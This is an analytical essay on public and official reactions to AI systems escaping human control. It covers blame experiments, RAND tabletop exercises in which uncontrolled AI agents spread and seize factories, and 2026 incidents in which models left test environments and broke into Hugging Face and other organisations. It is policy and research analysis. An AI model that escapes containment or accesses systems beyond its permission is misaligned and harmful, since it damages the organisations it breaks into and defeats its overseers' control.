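When an AI system escapes human control and does damage, people could see it as a broken machine, a trusted system that turned on them, or an enemy. Research on intent and betrayal suggests that each view would lead to a different reaction. No study appears to have compared all three directly, but experiments on blame, crisis exercises with officials, and several incidents in 2026 provide relevant evidence.

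### Three predictions

Suppose the chemical plant lets an AI run its cooling system. One night the AI locks out the operators, a tank overheats and fifteen people die.

| How people see the AI | Predicted reaction, compared with a burst valve that kills fifteen |
|---|---|
| Malfunction | About as strong: they want repairs and inspections |
| Betrayal | Stronger: they refuse to rely on such systems again, even if the systems are safer overall |
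| Attack | As strong as the reaction to a human enemy: they overestimate the damage, expect more attacks and want to strike back |

These are predictions, not findings. The research behind them concerns human wrongdoers and ordinary safety devices, so it may not apply to AI.

The betrayal prediction extends the experiments in which many people rejected a safer car because its air bag might kill them. It should apply mainly to people who relied on the AI, such as the plant's operators. If the same AI broke into a stranger's computer, the stranger would not have been trusting it and might be more likely to see the break-in as an attack.

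Governments may react differently from individuals. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals exploited an AI model whose developer the government had publicly funded. Acting against the developer meant admitting a failure of oversight and opposing a strategic asset. Officials in that position might feel more betrayed than anyone else but still respond more mildly.

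People can also see the AI as a faulty machine and react strongly anyway, because they think the company behind it was careless.

### One bank theft, three versions

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American participants about an AI that takes money by hacking bank accounts. They varied how much the AI chose for itself. In one version, the user orders the AI to hack the accounts. In another, the user only asks it to make money, and the AI chooses theft as the means. In the third, the AI also chooses the goal. It starts to seek power and hacks the accounts because it reasons that money would give it more influence.

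Between 52 and 56 people read each version. They used separate scales from 0 to 100 to rate how much the user and the AI were to blame.

| What the AI chooses | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The means | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The goal and the means | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Participants blamed the AI 26 points more when it chose the means. But the user was also innocent in that version, so some participants may simply have been looking for something else to blame.

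Letting the AI choose the goal as well as the method made almost no difference to how much people blamed it. If people see a power-seeking AI as an enemy, we would expect them to blame it more than an AI that picks a criminal way to carry out an innocent request. But the groups were small. If the ratings varied about as much as in an earlier study by the same researchers, the true difference could be up to about 10 points in either direction.

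Participants may have seen the theft as deliberate as soon as the AI chose it. In that earlier study, 50 people read only the version in which the AI chooses the means. Intent or foresight came up in 26 percent of their explanations, and the AI's autonomy in 20 percent.

Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a person hacked the accounts. A person who chose theft as the means got an average blame score of 94, about 20 points more than an AI that did the same. When the hacker was only following an order to steal, the gap was about 40 points (87 for a person and 47 for an AI). The score for an AI that chose to steal was therefore a little over halfway between the scores for an AI that followed an order to steal and a person who chose to.

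Another experiment added the company that developed the AI. When the company had skipped its security tests, participants saw the company and the AI as causes of the theft to about the same degree, even though the AI had done the hacking. They judged the company much the same when it had run the tests but ignored the results. Adding the company lowered participants' ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI.

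These results count against the view that people see an AI acting on its own as only a malfunction. But they don't show whether people see it as a traitor or an enemy, since either would deserve blame. Carro and Lagnado also didn't ask how large the losses seemed, how likely another theft was, or what anyone should do about it, and a person who blames the AI heavily might still want only a software update.

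### Judging machines by results

For *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues gave Americans dozens of scenarios in which either a person or a machine took the same action. They concluded that people judge humans more by their intentions and machines more by outcomes. In one scenario, a tsunami is approaching a town, and a politician or an algorithm tries to save everyone instead of choosing a safer plan that would save half. When the attempt failed, participants judged the algorithm more harshly, apparently because they gave the politician credit for meaning well.

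If people judge an escaped AI this way, the intent effect should be smaller for AI than for human attackers. People would still see a saboteur who broke into a water-treatment plant and failed to poison anyone as a would-be murderer, but they might react little to an AI that broke in and did no damage, even though the break-in would be a useful warning. After a disaster, people might judge the AI harshly whatever it had seemed to intend.

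The bank-theft results fit this only partly. The AI's goal again mattered little, but participants blamed the AI 26 points more when it chose the means, even though the outcome was the same. Hidalgo and colleagues mostly used scenarios about ordinary software and robots, and participants may see more intention in an AI that makes its own plans.

### Do people blame an AI more or less than a person?

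How much people blame an automated system varies by setting. In their review of earlier studies, Carro and Lagnado cite work on self-driving cars in which people blamed the automated system more than the human. In healthcare, people blamed the two about equally. In a story about farming, they blamed a robot less than a person or a company for the same decision.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found that people can hold a human more responsible for a mistake when their teammate is an AI. In four studies, about 1,800 participants considered stories in which a two-member team at a bank made a harmful mistake, such as turning down loan applicants from a protected group. Nothing in the stories showed which member was at fault. Participants gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the teammate was an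 AI than when it was another person. The effect appeared even when participants imagined that they were the human in the story.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy. Participants thought the AI had less freedom to act differently, so they held the human responsible. This also fits the bank thefts, where people blamed the AI more when it made a choice. Since an AI that escapes control seems to act freely almost by definition, people will probably blame it more than they would blame a supervised AI.

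Blaming an AI has few practical consequences, because nobody can fine it or sue it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied where the blame goes instead by asking 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of unintended harm, such as a fake kidnapping that used a voice cloned by AI. At first, 36 percent of participants gave some of the fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked participants to divide the fault again. Depending on how the researchers counted, participants moved some of the AI's share to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 percent of the answers that had blamed the AI.

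The company that ran the AI therefore didn't automatically get all the blame. After a real escape, people who are angry with the AI may blame its developer, its users or the organisation that failed to keep it out.

### Human-like descriptions

Reports of escapes often call an AI "rogue", which could encourage people to see it as an enemy instead of a faulty system. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* tested how much human-like wording affects people's views of AI. The 815 participants answered questions about AI before and after reading several pages about it. Some read that nobody understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read a version that referred to the models' mechanisms instead.

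The wording had little or no immediate effect on participants' views, including whether they thought people might lose control of AI. Another group of 97 people read articles about severe dangers from AI, and their views did change. A text's claims about AI may therefore affect readers' views more than whether it describes AI in human terms.

But both versions were neutral explanations of the technology, and neither described an AI causing harm. A word like "rogue" could matter more in a report of an actual break-in, because people are already asking whether someone meant to do it and the word suggests an answer.

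### A cyberattack of unknown origin

Officials have to decide what kind of event they are facing before they can respond to it. In four exercises in 2025, the research organisation RAND asked participants to play senior members of the US National Security Council. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenario, in which a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the country. Nobody knows who is responsible.

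Participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected:

- **China:** They considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- **Terrorists:** They wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- **An escaped AI:** They wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

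They thought it would be very hard to mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time. A wrong guess could therefore be costly, as an invented example shows. Suppose officials are sure that either China or an escaped AI is responsible. Mobilising against China when the AI did it would cost 100 units, mostly because of the risk of a needless war. Cooperating with China when China did it would cost 60. If *p* is the chance that China is responsible, mobilising is the better choice only when

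60p > 100(1 − p), so p > 62.5 percent

If the evidence supports a 50 percent chance that the damage was intentional, officials should cooperate, but they will mobilise if a tendency to see intent behind serious damage raises their estimate to 65 percent. This fairly small error can reverse the decision even if they estimate the damage correctly.

Participants also looked for steps that would help no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening cyber defences around critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They wanted better ways to trace an attack by an AI to its source and to tell whether it was intentional or an accident. Uncertainty about further attacks made them favour more aggressive action.

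The second half of each exercise was set a week later. Participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, were spreading around the world and had begun to take over factories. Nobody knew the agents' goals.

In all four exercises, participants then wanted to attack the AI. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They asked for research into the motives and psychology of such an AI, and for rules of engagement for fighting it. They also wanted a private channel to the Chinese government to deal with such threats.

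Participants' wish to destroy the AI looks much more like a response to an enemy than to a malfunction, but it doesn't mean that they hated the AI or thought it malicious. An AI that works around defences can require the same planning as an opponent, whether or not it means any harm, just as bacteria that evolve resistance can. If participants did see the AI as an enemy, that made them more willing to cooperate with China, their usual rival.

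### What the exercises can show

The exercises are good evidence of which options experienced people consider, what they want to know and which plans they think are missing. They can't show how much more strongly people react to an attack than to an accident. In the second half of the scenario, the source of the attack became known, but the danger also grew from 26 deaths to a worldwide crisis. Either change could explain why participants proposed more drastic measures.

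RAND also didn't randomly assign groups to different causes, and it made small changes to the scenario between runs. One group consisted of eleven current or former officials, while another had one official and eleven analysts. Across the four runs, only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials. People in the same room influence one another, so 50 participants in four groups provide much less independent evidence than 50 separate answers.

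RAND could avoid some of these problems by randomly varying the cause, as in the water-treatment experiment proposed earlier, and asking participants to write down their recommendations before any discussion. If half read about a foreign state and half about an escaped AI, about fifty people would be enough to detect a large difference (0.8 standard deviations).

RAND has also run exercises about a biological disaster. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that AI helped create, causing a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons.

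A main question for participants was whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. They gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help against both accidental and deliberate releases. This suggests that they wouldn't neglect an accidental danger just because enemies were also present. It doesn't mean they thought intent was unimportant, because every run included both an accident and hostile groups.

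In the European exercises, officials knew that criminals were misusing the AI, but they still spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They had no agreed threshold for when a series of AI-enabled attacks becomes a national crisis. Identifying the culprit may therefore not be enough for a quick response.

### Espionage in 2025 and escapes in 2026

Real events allow a rough comparison between people misusing an AI and AI systems acting outside the limits people set. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organisations worldwide. People chose the targets and the AI did most of the work. The group succeeded in a few cases.

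In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had left a test environment without human direction and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found that three of its models had gained access to three organisations' systems during tests, and in early August Meta reported a similar case. Public disclosures contained no sign of large-scale data theft or lasting damage, according to Xinhua's *News Analysis* (2026).

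| | Espionage reported in 2025 | Test incidents disclosed in July and August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone intend the break-ins? | Yes, according to Anthropic | No, according to the companies |
| Organisations affected | About 30 targeted, with a few successful break-ins | Five |
| Known harm | Theft of private data | No known lasting damage |

The intentional harm was therefore the more serious one. If hostile intent and greater damage both strengthen reactions, the espionage should have drawn the stronger response.

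The attack alarmed lawmakers. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Senator Chris Murphy called for AI regulation to become a national priority, even though people working for a foreign government had directed the attack.

The public response to the 2026 incidents was at least as forceful. The White House was monitoring the OpenAI case within days (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, news emerged of a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, lawmakers from both parties demanded information from OpenAI in separate inquiries (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of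 AI startup*).

This doesn't mean officials consider an escaped AI worse than foreign spies. Congress can question an American company and pass laws that bind it, but it has little power over a Chinese intelligence operation. Much of the government's response to espionage may also have been secret. States have long spied on each other. An AI breaking out of a test was new to most people and may have seemed to reveal more about the future. The three companies' disclosures also came within about two weeks of one another, when AI was more capable than in November 2025.

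### Who officials blamed in 2026

Officials often described the 2026 incidents as attacks but mostly treated them as the result of carelessness. A Senate subcommittee called its 30 September hearing "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". But its chairman, Josh Hawley, spoke the way people usually talk about accidents, asking why developers shouldn't have to pay for damage their systems cause and saying "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He had earlier called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

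Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology also sued OpenAI under California's law on unauthorised access to computers, a kind of law often used against hackers. The group asked for a court order barring OpenAI and its AI agents from accessing other people's systems without permission, but did not ask for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious.

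At the hearing, senators disagreed about whether slowing AI development would give China the lead, according to Liu. Although the immediate problem was an American company's own models, some senators weighed it against the danger from a foreign competitor.

Experts also disagreed about what had happened. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called the OpenAI case a "warning shot" in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). Andrew Soltan, a researcher at Oxford, told the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that this was not AI "going rogue on its own", because people had deliberately turned off safeguards for the test. Others suspected that the companies were advertising their models' power. Xinhua had a political reason to emphasise American companies' failings and the possibility of hype.

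The incidents differed in ways that matter for judging intent. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the connection open. The models treated real organisations as part of the exercise, which resembles an honest mistake. OpenAI's models apparently targeted Hugging Face to get information they needed for their task, which is closer to a person knowingly breaking a rule to reach a goal. In both cases people had told the models to practise hacking, so neither is good evidence that the models were hostile to anyone.

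Calling the incidents malfunctions doesn't make them less likely to recur. Anthropic found its three cases in more than 141,000 test records, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, a million more tests under the same conditions would produce about 21 more cases on average. Anthropic suspended tests that could reach the public internet while it added safeguards. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described other, less serious cases. Some involved US government websites, but Anthropic said the effects were minimal. It informed the agencies and briefed the White House.

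In the Hugging Face case, the public briefly didn't know who was responsible. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack, and OpenAI revealed days later that its own models had carried it out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). The explanation was fairly easy to accept because both companies were American and OpenAI was admitting fault.

If an American company's models broke into a Chinese ministry, Chinese officials would find it harder to accept that nobody had ordered it. They had to make a similar judgment after the United States bombed their embassy in Belgrade. Most of the evidence would again be in American hands, and the skill of the break-in could look like proof of a deliberate plan. They might then respond to an escaped AI as an attack by the United States, even if they never thought of the AI itself as an enemy.
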